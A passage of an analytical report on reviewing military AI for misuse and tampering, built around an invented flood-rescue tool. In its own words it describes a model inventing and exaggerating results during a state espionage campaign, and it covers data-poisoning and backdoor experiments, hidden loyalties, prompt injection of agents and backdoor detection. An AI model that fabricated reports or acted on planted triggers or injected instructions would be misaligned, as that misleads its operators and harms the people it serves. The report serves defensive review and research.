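Doubling the assumed rate from 5% to 10% nearly triples the addition. At 20%, the restricted tool does more harm than the unrestricted one does at 5%. Tests rarely narrow the rate down much. If a red team succeeds once in 20 tries, its best estimate is 5%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%, so open access could add anything from nothing to 23 successes. Five successes in a hundred trials would narrow the interval to between 1.6% and 11%, but would take five times as much work. The red team may also be more or less skilled than the real attackers, and more trials won't correct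 that error.

A ministry can be more confident about the restriction, which cuts the addition by 80% in every row. It can therefore decide that limiting access is worthwhile without knowing how dangerous the tool is.

That holds only if the 20 attempts that keep access are typical. Suppose they come from the 20 most skilled people, who succeed 5% of the time without the tool and 20% with it, and the tool doesn't help anyone else. With open access, the totals are still 2 successes without the tool and 5 with it. But the skilled group accounts for all 3 extra successes, so a restriction that lets them in prevents none of these. This matters for armed forces because the people they admit are often the ones with the training to do the most damage.

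A tool can raise the number of attempts as well as their success rate, because it can attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If attempts rise from 100 to 150 and the success rate rises from 2% to 5%, successes rise from 2 to 7.5, so the tool has added 5.5. A reviewer should give the ministry a range of estimates and name the assumption that affects it most, because a single figure such as "0.6 incidents a year" is a guess that looks like a measurement.

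### What biologists do before an experiment

Biologists have been reviewing dual-use work for much longer. On July 20, 2026, the White House approved a policy that replaces the 2024 US policy on "dual use research of concern". According to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from ASPR, the federal health emergency agency, everyone involved in a project must review it and attest that it is not prohibited before funding or work can proceed. A body independent of the laboratory is supposed to examine potentially dangerous research.

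The old rules relied mainly on lists. The law firm Butler Snow describes the new policy as a shift to a broader, risk-based test, and much of that test concerns an experiment's results. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page gives examples, such as making an organism spread more easily, changing which species it can infect or recreating one that has died out. A scientist can no longer assume that an experiment is fine because the microbe is not on a list.

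A defence ministry could usefully borrow this idea and send a system for review whenever the system can find or follow a particular person, rank people or places for attack, or get into a computer without the owner's permission. The flood tool would not have appeared on a list of weapons software, but under this rule it would have gone to a reviewer as soon as the update let it recognise the same person in several images.

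Under the biology rules, assessment also continues after approval. Infection Control Today (2026) reports that lead scientists must continuously check whether their work has moved into a restricted category. They know the work best, but they also want it to continue, so the outside body's review is important.

It is too early to say whether the new system works. The National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave the government 90 days to set up the independent body and 120 days to write detailed guidance, which put the deadlines in October and November. Experiments already flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until the body and the guidance are both in place. Granted AI, a company that advises on grants, estimates that universities have until about late January 2027 to set up their own review groups.

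AI is also harder to review than an experiment. A grant application names the organism and describes what the scientist plans to do to it, but a general-purpose model comes with no such plan, and a customer may think of a harmful use a year later. Even so, a defence ministry can withhold a contract until someone has reviewed the system, much as the government can withhold a grant.

The ministry may have to pay for that review, because the supplier probably has not done one. Boulanin and colleagues found that the small and medium-sized firms they consulted commonly said dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. These firms also felt far less equipped than the big AI companies to deal with them. The consultations were not a representative survey, so they do not show what share of small firms neglect the issue. The finding is still plausible, because a company with 15 staff and one large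 customer will fix what that customer complains about, and a ministry has little reason to complain that its flood tool is very good at recognising people. If the misuse section of such a supplier's file is blank, the supplier most likely did not look for possible misuse.

### Which harms get left off the list

An assessment can follow every step and still miss an important harm if the people who chose its threat profiles left that harm out. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that debate about dual-use AI has concentrated on whether models might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They think this has drawn attention away from how armed forces already use AI to gather intelligence, watch people and pick targets.

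Their argument centres on personal data. Companies train commercial models on millions of people's text and pictures, some of them collected for advertising. The same material is useful for surveillance, so a commercial model can link what someone once posted online to a military target list. The usual controls do little to prevent this. Rules that cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power miss small models that are good at finding people. Keeping a model's inner workings secret does not protect the data either, since attackers can extract some of it by asking the model questions.

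Khlaaf and colleagues point to Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, which they say used unreliable personal data and contributed to many civilian deaths in Gaza. They acknowledge that neither is a general-purpose commercial model, but argue that the two systems set a precedent that commercial models are now following. They conclude that developers may have to remove personal data from training, and that armed forces may have to keep their AI separate from commercial models altogether.

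NIST's draft supports the complaint about attention. Its examples of misuse are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sexual images of children or of people who did not consent. It has long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on hacking, but none on following a person through drone footage. A reviewer who used only those examples could approve the flood tool without considering how the border analyst might use it.

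The concern with extreme weapons is also reasonable. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people works out at an average of 1,000 deaths a year, more than from a targeting system that wrongly kills 100 people every year. But the one-in-10,000 figure is a guess, while the 100 deaths would actually happen, which is a reason to assess both harms, as the method allows. Boulanin and colleagues reach a similar view from the developers' side. They found that experts disagree about which AI risks are most urgent, but that the same habits of looking ahead and testing can deal with the whole range.

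The proposed remedy is less convincing than the diagnosis. The flood tool did not need the wanted man's picture in its training data, because the analyst could upload one. Removing every picture of a person from the training data might prevent that search, but the tool would then be useless for finding families on roofs. Keeping military AI separate from commercial models would protect some data, but armed forces could still build their own targeting software, as Israel did. For surveillance, it matters more which databases a system can reach and who may search them.

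### Restricted access to hacking models in 2026

The largest current attempt to limit misuse by limiting access involves AI models that are very good at finding software vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. A model that helps defenders find and fix a vulnerability can also help attackers find and exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work.

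About 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, initially took part in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing. In June Anthropic added 150 more, among them power and water companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also joined.

Since October 6 Anthropic has sorted applicants into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules:

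| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming reported weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Anthropic |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Anthropic |
| Specialized | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | Anthropic and the US government |

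A government team that wants the middle tier must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. It must also show proof of skill, such as a professional certificate or a redacted report of an earlier test. Every tier bans extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. These rules come close to a scope statement because they specify users, functions and approvals that an auditor could check.

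The checks are weaker than the list of requirements suggests. Applicants themselves attest that they have the required security controls, and Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days. Anthropic normally keeps records of use to look for abuse, but some organisations have an exemption that lets them use the models without Anthropic keeping these records. If a defence ministry has such an exemption, its own logs may be the only evidence of what its staff did.

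No one in the process is an independent reviewer. Anthropic sells the access, and the US government, which helps to vet the top tier, has its own hackers who might want to use it. Their judgment may be good, but a reviewer should still ask to see their reasons for accepting a particular applicant.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and has opened it more widely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with automated identity checks for the individuals. In August the company added Blue and Red tiers and a newer model for approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its application form, states that the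 company does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. Identity checks can confirm who applicants are but cannot show how they will behave after approval.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group from a private online chat got around Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview the day the company announced Glasswing. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's web address from details hackers had obtained in an earlier leak. The group reportedly kept using the model for weeks but did not attack anyone with it. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the intrusion affected its core systems.

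No known harm followed, but that was luck, because Anthropic's safeguards did not ensure that the group would behave well. In the invented example, if a leak made the tool available for another 20 attempts, the addition would double from 0.6 to 1.2. A reviewer should therefore count everyone who can reach a model, including contractors and anyone who might hijack an account or steal the model, not just the people on the approved list.

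Access has also been erratic for the defenders it is meant to help. CISA, the US agency that protects civilian government networks, got full access to Mythos Preview only in June, two months after the first companies, and still had no clear White House guidance on using it, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That month the US government also blocked a newer model, Mythos 5. Two weeks later it restored access for more than 100 trusted American organisations, according to *Слишком опасна для всех — но не для своих* (Antipov, 2026), which cites earlier press accounts. A defender who loses a tool for two weeks may leave security holes open that an attacker will find by other means, and a misuse assessment should include that risk.

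The benefits are large by Anthropic's figures. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified weaknesses between April and July. Anthropic thinks the real number is much higher because it surveyed only some partners. But finding weaknesses does not fix them, and when Anthropic (2026) launched a further programme for defenders on October 8, it conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Until someone repairs the software, attackers could also use a stolen list of these weaknesses.

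What attackers could do without the tool also changes over time. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'Act now'* that in June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. If attackers can get such a model elsewhere, the 2% success rate in the example might rise to 4%. The restricted tool would then add only 0.2 successes a year instead of 0.6. Its supplier could truthfully say that its added risk had fallen by two-thirds, even though total successes had risen from 2.6 to 4.2 a year. A ministry needs both numbers, because the added risk helps it decide whether to restrict this tool, and the total helps it decide how much to spend on defence.

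The tools change even faster. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model, which Anthropic released in November, is better at finding weaknesses and, in controlled tests, less likely to break out of its closed environment. Because one risk has risen and another has fallen, the old estimate no longer applies. All three tiers include new models as they come out, so an army team that Anthropic approved in October could be using the stronger model by mid-November while its misuse assessment still describes the old one.

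## How adversaries capture or manipulate a system

Reviewers who assess misuse assume that the system works as its owner believes. An adversary can make that assumption false by corrupting the training data, stealing the model or taking over someone's account. Many people handle the flood tool between the collection of its first training images and its use at the rescue desk, and an attacker can exploit each stage in a different way.

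### Poisoned training data

Training adjusts a model until its outputs match a large collection of examples. Suppliers gather many of these examples from the public web, where anyone can publish, or buy them from contractors. An attacker who gets examples into the collection may be able to plant a backdoor, which could make the flood tool ignore any roof painted with a certain mark. Tests that did not include the mark would not reveal the backdoor.

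Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, then the largest experiment of its kind. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that a poisoned model would write nonsense whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

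A hundred documents had no clear effect, but 250 worked at every model size. The team measured the effect with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably garbled, and the trigger raised the score by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts a finished model to a task. The team taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

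An attacker can easily write 250 web pages, but getting them into one supplier's training data is harder because suppliers filter what they collect. Even so, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. The operator would notice nothing until the trigger appeared. The useful record lists where each batch of training data came from, who supplied it and when. A ministry that buys a commercial model may never see such a list.

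### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some poisoned training data works only after somebody mixes it with clean data. A supplier who tests a suspicious batch by training a small model on it alone can therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

Their simplest experiment used a small network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers trained it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and wrongly labelled 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without that patch. The network then misread only 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch as 7s. They repeated the training with 9,000 extra pictures of 0 to 4, all correctly labelled and without the patch. The error rate rose to 60.5%, while the network almost never read digits without the patch as 7s.

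Every poisoned picture contains both a low digit and a patch, so the network cannot learn from those pictures alone which of the two means "7". The clean pictures show that low digits are not 7s, so the network learns to associate the patch with "7".

The same thing happened with a language model, even though inspecting the poisoned data would have revealed nothing wrong. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German words. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. Extra training on the poisoned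 lists alone did not have this effect.

Clarke and colleagues offer a formula for how much of the hidden behaviour the model picks up:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here L is the fraction of the behaviour that the model learns, p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for clean data that differ only in lacking the trigger. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. If a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, but adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The researchers chose these constants to illustrate the idea, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is not strong evidence for the formula. The formula also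 doesn't explain why another model, Gemma, learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

The flood tool would be at risk if its supplier bought pictures from two contractors and checked each delivery separately. One contractor's poisoned pictures might do little until they are mixed with the other's clean ones. A reviewer should therefore ask for tests of the final mixture, and for a record of anything that identifies one source, such as a watermark or a standard phrase. When Clarke and colleagues removed the users' names from the number lists, the effect disappeared in all nine versions they tried. They suggest removing such marks before mixing data, but have not tested this as a defence.

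Suppliers also screen training data for harmful content. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers told a Claude model to write data that would pass such a screen and still make a small research model misbehave. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the screen, which resembled one that Anthropic uses. An outsider would seldom have that advantage, but an employee might. The screen is also only one of several defences.

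### From small models to fielded systems

None of these experiments involved a fielded defence system. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed the same as the models grew twentyfold, so 250 could plausibly be enough for much larger commercial models too. But writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and making a targeting assistant misjudge one type of vehicle might take far more poisoned documents.

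Commercial models go through a lot of further training before release, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive it. In one of their experiments, extra training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive further training as inconclusive. Clarke and colleagues used language models of about 4 and 8 billion parameters, mostly with a light form of fine-tuning, and did not test training from scratch.

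The results may apply better to a modest product like the flood tool than to a leading chatbot. A small supplier is likely to fine-tune an existing model on a few thousand of its own pictures, much as these researchers did. If poisoned data enters at that stage, there is less later training that could remove its effect. For the biggest models, the experiments are a good reason to demand records of training data, but they can't show how likely it is that somebody has poisoned the model a ministry uses.

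### Compromised suppliers and components

An attacker can target a company that handles the finished system instead of tampering with the training data. The flood tool's supplier may depend on a cloud provider, a software library and a firm that tests its updates. The attacker needs to compromise only one of them, preferably one with many customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a group that broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of the provider's customers.

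Customers may not know which model they are using. Anthropic found that its Chinese competitor Moonshot had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One user, who Anthropic thinks probably belonged to the Chinese military, had asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. Moonshot thereby sent an American company footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites.

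The account comes from a competitor, but the risk applies to any armed force that reaches a model through a reseller. The user would probably notice at most a change in writing style. A model's fingerprint would help if the ministry ran the model on its own computers. If the model runs elsewhere, the ministry needs network records that show where requests go and a contract that lets an auditor trace them to their final destination.

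### Stolen models

A model's weights are the parameters it has learned, stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file can remove the model's safeguards and run it without the supplier's monitoring. A model with 13 billion parameters takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The thief needs access to where the file is stored and a way to get it out.

A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the operator sees no change. The thief can then test thousands of disguises on the copy in private until the flood tool misses a person in every picture. The best evidence of theft would be a record of who opened the file and of unusually large transfers out of the building. If the supplier holds another copy, the ministry's logs would not show whether that one was stolen.

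A Russian-linked group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 came close to this kind of theft in 2026. It stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied its parts. Anthropic does not report that the group obtained model weights.

Competitors can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights, by asking it questions in bulk and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic attributes 151 million such exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. It warns that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. The supplier could see a burst of similar questions from thousands of new accounts in its logs, but a defence customer would have no reason to notice it.

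### Hidden loyalty

An insider can build a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it secretly serves some person or group while appearing to serve its owner. For example, an engineer at the flood tool's supplier could train the tool to leave one militia's lorries out of every list, and the lists would still look complete to the coordinator. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a worse version, in which a targeting system behaves normally during tests and then directs attacks at allied forces when certain conditions arise. They cite research suggesting that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including red-team tests.

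An insider who wants to plant a backdoor needs permission to change the training data or the model, and colleagues who do not check the changes closely. The trigger can be as simple as a name, as "Michael" was in the German experiment. Clarke and colleagues also trained five backdoors into one model at once, each linking a different name to a different language.

The fingerprint in the scope statement would not reveal tampering if the insider acted before the ministry approved the model, because the ministry would have recorded the fingerprint of the corrupted version. The reviewer would need the history of every training run, including the names of the person who started it and a second person who checked the change. Instructions from senior officials should be recorded in the same way, since a minister might want the tool to be loyal to them personally.

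Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misbehaviour, including any hidden loyalty, is low in Anthropic's own models. This is a developer's judgment of its own staff and safeguards, so it offers little reassurance about a supplier with 15 employees, three of whom can retrain the model without approval.

### Hijacked accounts

Stealing a password is usually easier than corrupting a model. Programs that use an AI service identify themselves with an access key, a long password that developers sometimes leave in public code by mistake. Anthropic found criminals searching 1.8 million Android apps for such secrets. A thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run an attack at the owner's expense. The key also hides the thief, because the logs record the activity under the owner's name. One political hacker ran a campaign against European parties and media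 for a month entirely on stolen keys.

A reviewer looking for scope expansion could mistake an adversary's use of an account for misuse by its owner. If the logs show that someone used a border analyst's account to search for a man at three in the morning, the analyst may have broken the rules, or a foreign intelligence service may have used the account. Auditors should compare the login with the analyst's shifts, usual device and location before accusing anyone. An unexpectedly large bill may be the operator's first sign that an adversary is using the system.

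### State hackers and commercial models

Government hackers now use commercial AI models to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

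The group lied to Claude rather than capturing it, claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Its software also split each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to a break-in, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human supervisor for two to ten minutes.

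The pace of requests helped expose the operation, since no human team could have sent several a second for so long. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims. Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its claims.

GTG-20006, the group that stole the drone software, is a more recent case and closer to the battlefield. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. AI agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware, then rewrote it until it went undetected. To reach particular people, the group also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi.

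Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes the group's link to Russia as suspected. Anthropic bases the link on the group's methods and targets, a Russian-speaking member, and public reporting that connects the group to the espionage unit Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had separately described the hotel method in July. The estimate of how much work the AI did in the 2025 case comes only from Anthropic, which can see what people ask Claude but not what they do with other models.

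Investigators used to treat skilful work as a sign that a state was behind an attack. Anthropic thinks this no longer holds, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that once took a team. In one of its 2026 cases, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies. A defence reviewer who finds a sophisticated intrusion should therefore be slow to attribute it to a government.

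### Deceiving the sensors

An adversary can mislead a system without breaking into it. The smuggler with the blue tarpaulin only needs to know what the flood tool misses and to act before the drone arrives. The software works as designed, and the logs record an ordinary picture with nobody in it. False radio or location signals can mislead other sensors in the same way.

Such deception is hard to tell apart from plain error. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that military models often perform worse in conditions unlike their training, sometimes because of differences that a person would consider irrelevant. A system that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. If the flood tool misses six people in one valley, smugglers may have fooled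 it, or the valley may have roofs unlike those in its training data.

An operator is most likely to notice an error when another source contradicts the tool, for example when a villager phones from a roof that the tool has marked as empty. The reviewer needs the original picture to find the cause, but the flood tool's scope statement requires the ministry to delete images after 30 days. This is a good privacy rule, and the ministry could keep it while letting the auditors seal a small set of disputed pictures until they finish.

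### Prompt injection

Adversaries can also exploit AI agents, which read material from strangers and then act. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker can do this without a password, as long as the agent reads the text and has access to something valuable.

One Russian-speaking criminal group used this method against a company that sells AI services. Anthropic reports that the group planted instructions in a system the company used for automated testing, and the system output the passwords and access keys it held. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar techniques. It hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model but never did.

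The victims were businesses, but Pentagon staff use agents too. Suppose the army gives the flood engineers an agent that reads villagers' messages and drafts orders for the boats. An attacker could send a message instructing it to forward the positions of every boat. The agent might still draft the orders correctly, so the engineers would see nothing odd. An investigator would need a log of everything the agent read and did, in order, because a log of the engineers' requests would not contain the attacker's instruction. If the agent can't send messages outside the rescue desk, the attack achieves much less.

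### Can a supplier capture its customer?

Some writers also count the legitimate supplier as a threat. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a company can gain power over military decisions without breaking any rule. It can build limits into its model, change the model's behaviour through updates or threaten to withdraw it. It may be the only party able to explain why the model refused a request. Officers may also gradually adapt their procedures to whatever the product does well. Wei and Shu accept that none of this requires bad intentions, but warn that dependence can turn into "decision capture".

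"Capture" is too strong a word for this. Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon prompted the paper, stated its limits openly, whereas a spy with a stolen password acts in secret. Dependence comes closer to capture when the customer can't refuse an update or do its work without the supplier. Wei and Shu sensibly propose testing whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

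One proposed remedy is to make models replaceable. The state would own a software layer between the models and their users. This layer would put every model's answers into a common format, apply the state's own limits, keep the logs and prevent an answer from triggering an attack without human approval. If one model became unavailable, the armed forces could switch to another or continue with reduced functions. A ministry that found a backdoor in a model could also remove that model without shutting down the whole system.

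Wei and Shu present no experiment and keep parts of their design secret, so its drawbacks are hard to judge. Testing alone could take a lot of time. If each new version takes three weeks to test and each supplier releases four a year, two models need 24 weeks of testing a year, compared with 12 for one. A common format may lose features that only one model offers. The shared layer would also be an attractive target, since anyone who captured it would control the limits and logs for every model.

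A backup model may not be independent of the model it is meant to replace. A customer who kept Kimi as a backup for Claude could unknowingly have been sending requests to Claude, and a model trained on another model's answers may have picked up some of its faults.

Being able to replace a model easily also shifts power from the supplier to the state. A state that can change models overnight is better protected from a supplier's whims, but it can also drop any supplier that objects to surveillance. People who trust parliament and the courts to keep the army in check will see little loss in this, while others may want the supplier to keep some leverage.

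The flood engineers probably do not need a second model, because they could sort pictures by hand for a few weeks. A second model is much easier to justify for a targeting platform such as Maven.

### What each route requires and leaves behind

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the operator would notice | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | A way to get a few hundred examples into the data | Nothing until the trigger appears | Source of every batch, and tests of the final mixture |
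| Compromised supplier or component | Access to one company in the chain | Perhaps a change in style or speed | Model fingerprint, update history and network destinations |
| Stolen model | Access to the stored file and a way to copy it out | Nothing | File-access and data-transfer logs, at the supplier as well |
| Hidden loyalty | An insider who can change the data or model unchecked | Lists that look complete but always omit the same thing | History of training runs, with a second person's approval |
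| Hijacked account | A password or access key | Odd hours or a large bill | Login times, devices and places, compared with staff shifts |
| Deceived sensor | Knowledge of what the model misses, and access to the scene | Another source disagrees | Original images or signals |
| Prompt injection | An agent that reads outside material and can reach something valuable | Often nothing, because the task still gets done | Everything the agent read and did, in order |
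| Dependence on one supplier (disputed) | A customer with no workable alternative | Refused tasks, unwanted updates or higher prices | Contracts, version history and results of practice switches |

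## Testing for tampering and manipulation

Logs and training records can reveal many of these attacks, provided that someone kept them and nobody altered them. A careful reviewer also tests the system itself. For the flood tool, the auditors and the two specialists they hired could work in this order:

1. Find out where the training data, the base model and the other software came from.
2. Confirm that the model at the rescue desk is the one they are about to test.
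3. Search that model for backdoors.
4. Attack the whole system as an adversary would.
5. Repeat the attacks outdoors, in the conditions the engineers work in.

The steps that take little effort come first, and a mistake in one of them can invalidate the later ones. Even a flawless search for backdoors is useless if the rescue desk runs a different model from the one tested.

### Tracing where everything came from

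The supplier should be able to list every batch of training pictures with its source and date. The auditors can check a few batches against the contractors' own delivery notes. If a contractor delivered 40,000 pictures and the supplier trained on 40,300, somebody has to explain the other 300. Even a discrepancy that small could matter, because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to poison their language models.

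A small supplier probably started from a public model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could download such a model, add a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name. The auditors can catch this by comparing the file's fingerprint with one from the original developer. They should also keep a copy of the genuine base model so they can examine only what later training changed, which makes a backdoor much easier to find.

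Records that look in order can't rule out tampering by an insider or through a contractor's hacked computer. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. Even a perfect list of data sources would not have exposed that.

### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

The auditors should calculate the fingerprint themselves from the model file on the rescue desk's computer, since a version number on a screen doesn't prove which file is installed. They also need fingerprints of the settings and the image-processing software. If somebody raises the tool's confidence threshold for reporting a person from 50% to 90%, fewer people will appear on the list even though the model file is unchanged.

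If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the auditors may not be able to access its file, but they can send the model 200 stored pictures every week and compare its scores with those from the original test. This would probably reveal a routine update but could easily miss a malicious replacement, because an attacker can train a backdoored model to give nearly the same scores on ordinary pictures.

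### Why random tests miss backdoors

Showing the tool a lot of flood pictures and counting its mistakes works well for finding common errors but very badly for finding backdoors.

Suppose the tool fails on a proportion p of all inputs, and the testers pick n inputs at random, independently of one another. The tool gets any one input right with probability 1 − p, so it gets all n right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is whatever remains:

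1 − (1 − p)^n

A tool that fails 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of failing at least once in 300 independent tests. Testers who see no failures in 300 tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other large numbers of tests, the corresponding limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 300 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
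|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | About 3 million |

If a backdoor's trigger appears in one input in a million, the 300 tests have a 0.03% chance of including it. This calculation assumes that the test pictures resemble those the tool will process in use. But an attacker can choose a mark that appears on no roof in the test collection, and then even three million tests would have no chance of finding it.

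A smuggler who knows the mark that triggers the failure can paint it on every roof that matters. A model that almost never fails in the laboratory may then fail every time in an attack, so testers have to search for the trigger deliberately.

### What TrojAI achieved

TrojAI was the largest public effort to automate that search. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced it in 2019 and published the final report in January 2026. The programme assumed that the buyer has the finished model but little or no access to the data and process that produced it, an assumption that suits a defence ministry well.

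NIST and its partners trained large collections of clean and backdoored models. They gave research teams labelled examples to practise on and kept other models secret for the test. Each team then submitted a program, which NIST ran on computers cut off from the internet. The program could open the whole model file, but the researchers could not look at the secret models or intervene manually. Later rounds were harder, and in some the teams got just one clean and one backdoored example.

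The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it works much less well on larger models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output. For the flood tool, it would search for a small patch that makes the tool miss people in almost any picture. Finding one would be a good reason to suspect a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes far more computing power than weight analysis, and it works poorly when a model has several triggers or when the trigger is large or varies.

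NIST's main score, known as AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are some of the results for trigger inversion:

| Models under test | Date of round | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.61 to 0.93, depending on the team |
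| Text classifiers | April 2021 | 0.79 to 0.94, depending on the team |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 for two teams |

These impressive scores somewhat overstate performance, because Reese and colleagues list only the rounds in which trigger inversion worked acceptably, a little over half of them. A detector with a high score can also raise many false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If 10 models in 1,000 have a backdoor, it will flag 9 of them and 99 clean models, so only one alarm in twelve is real.

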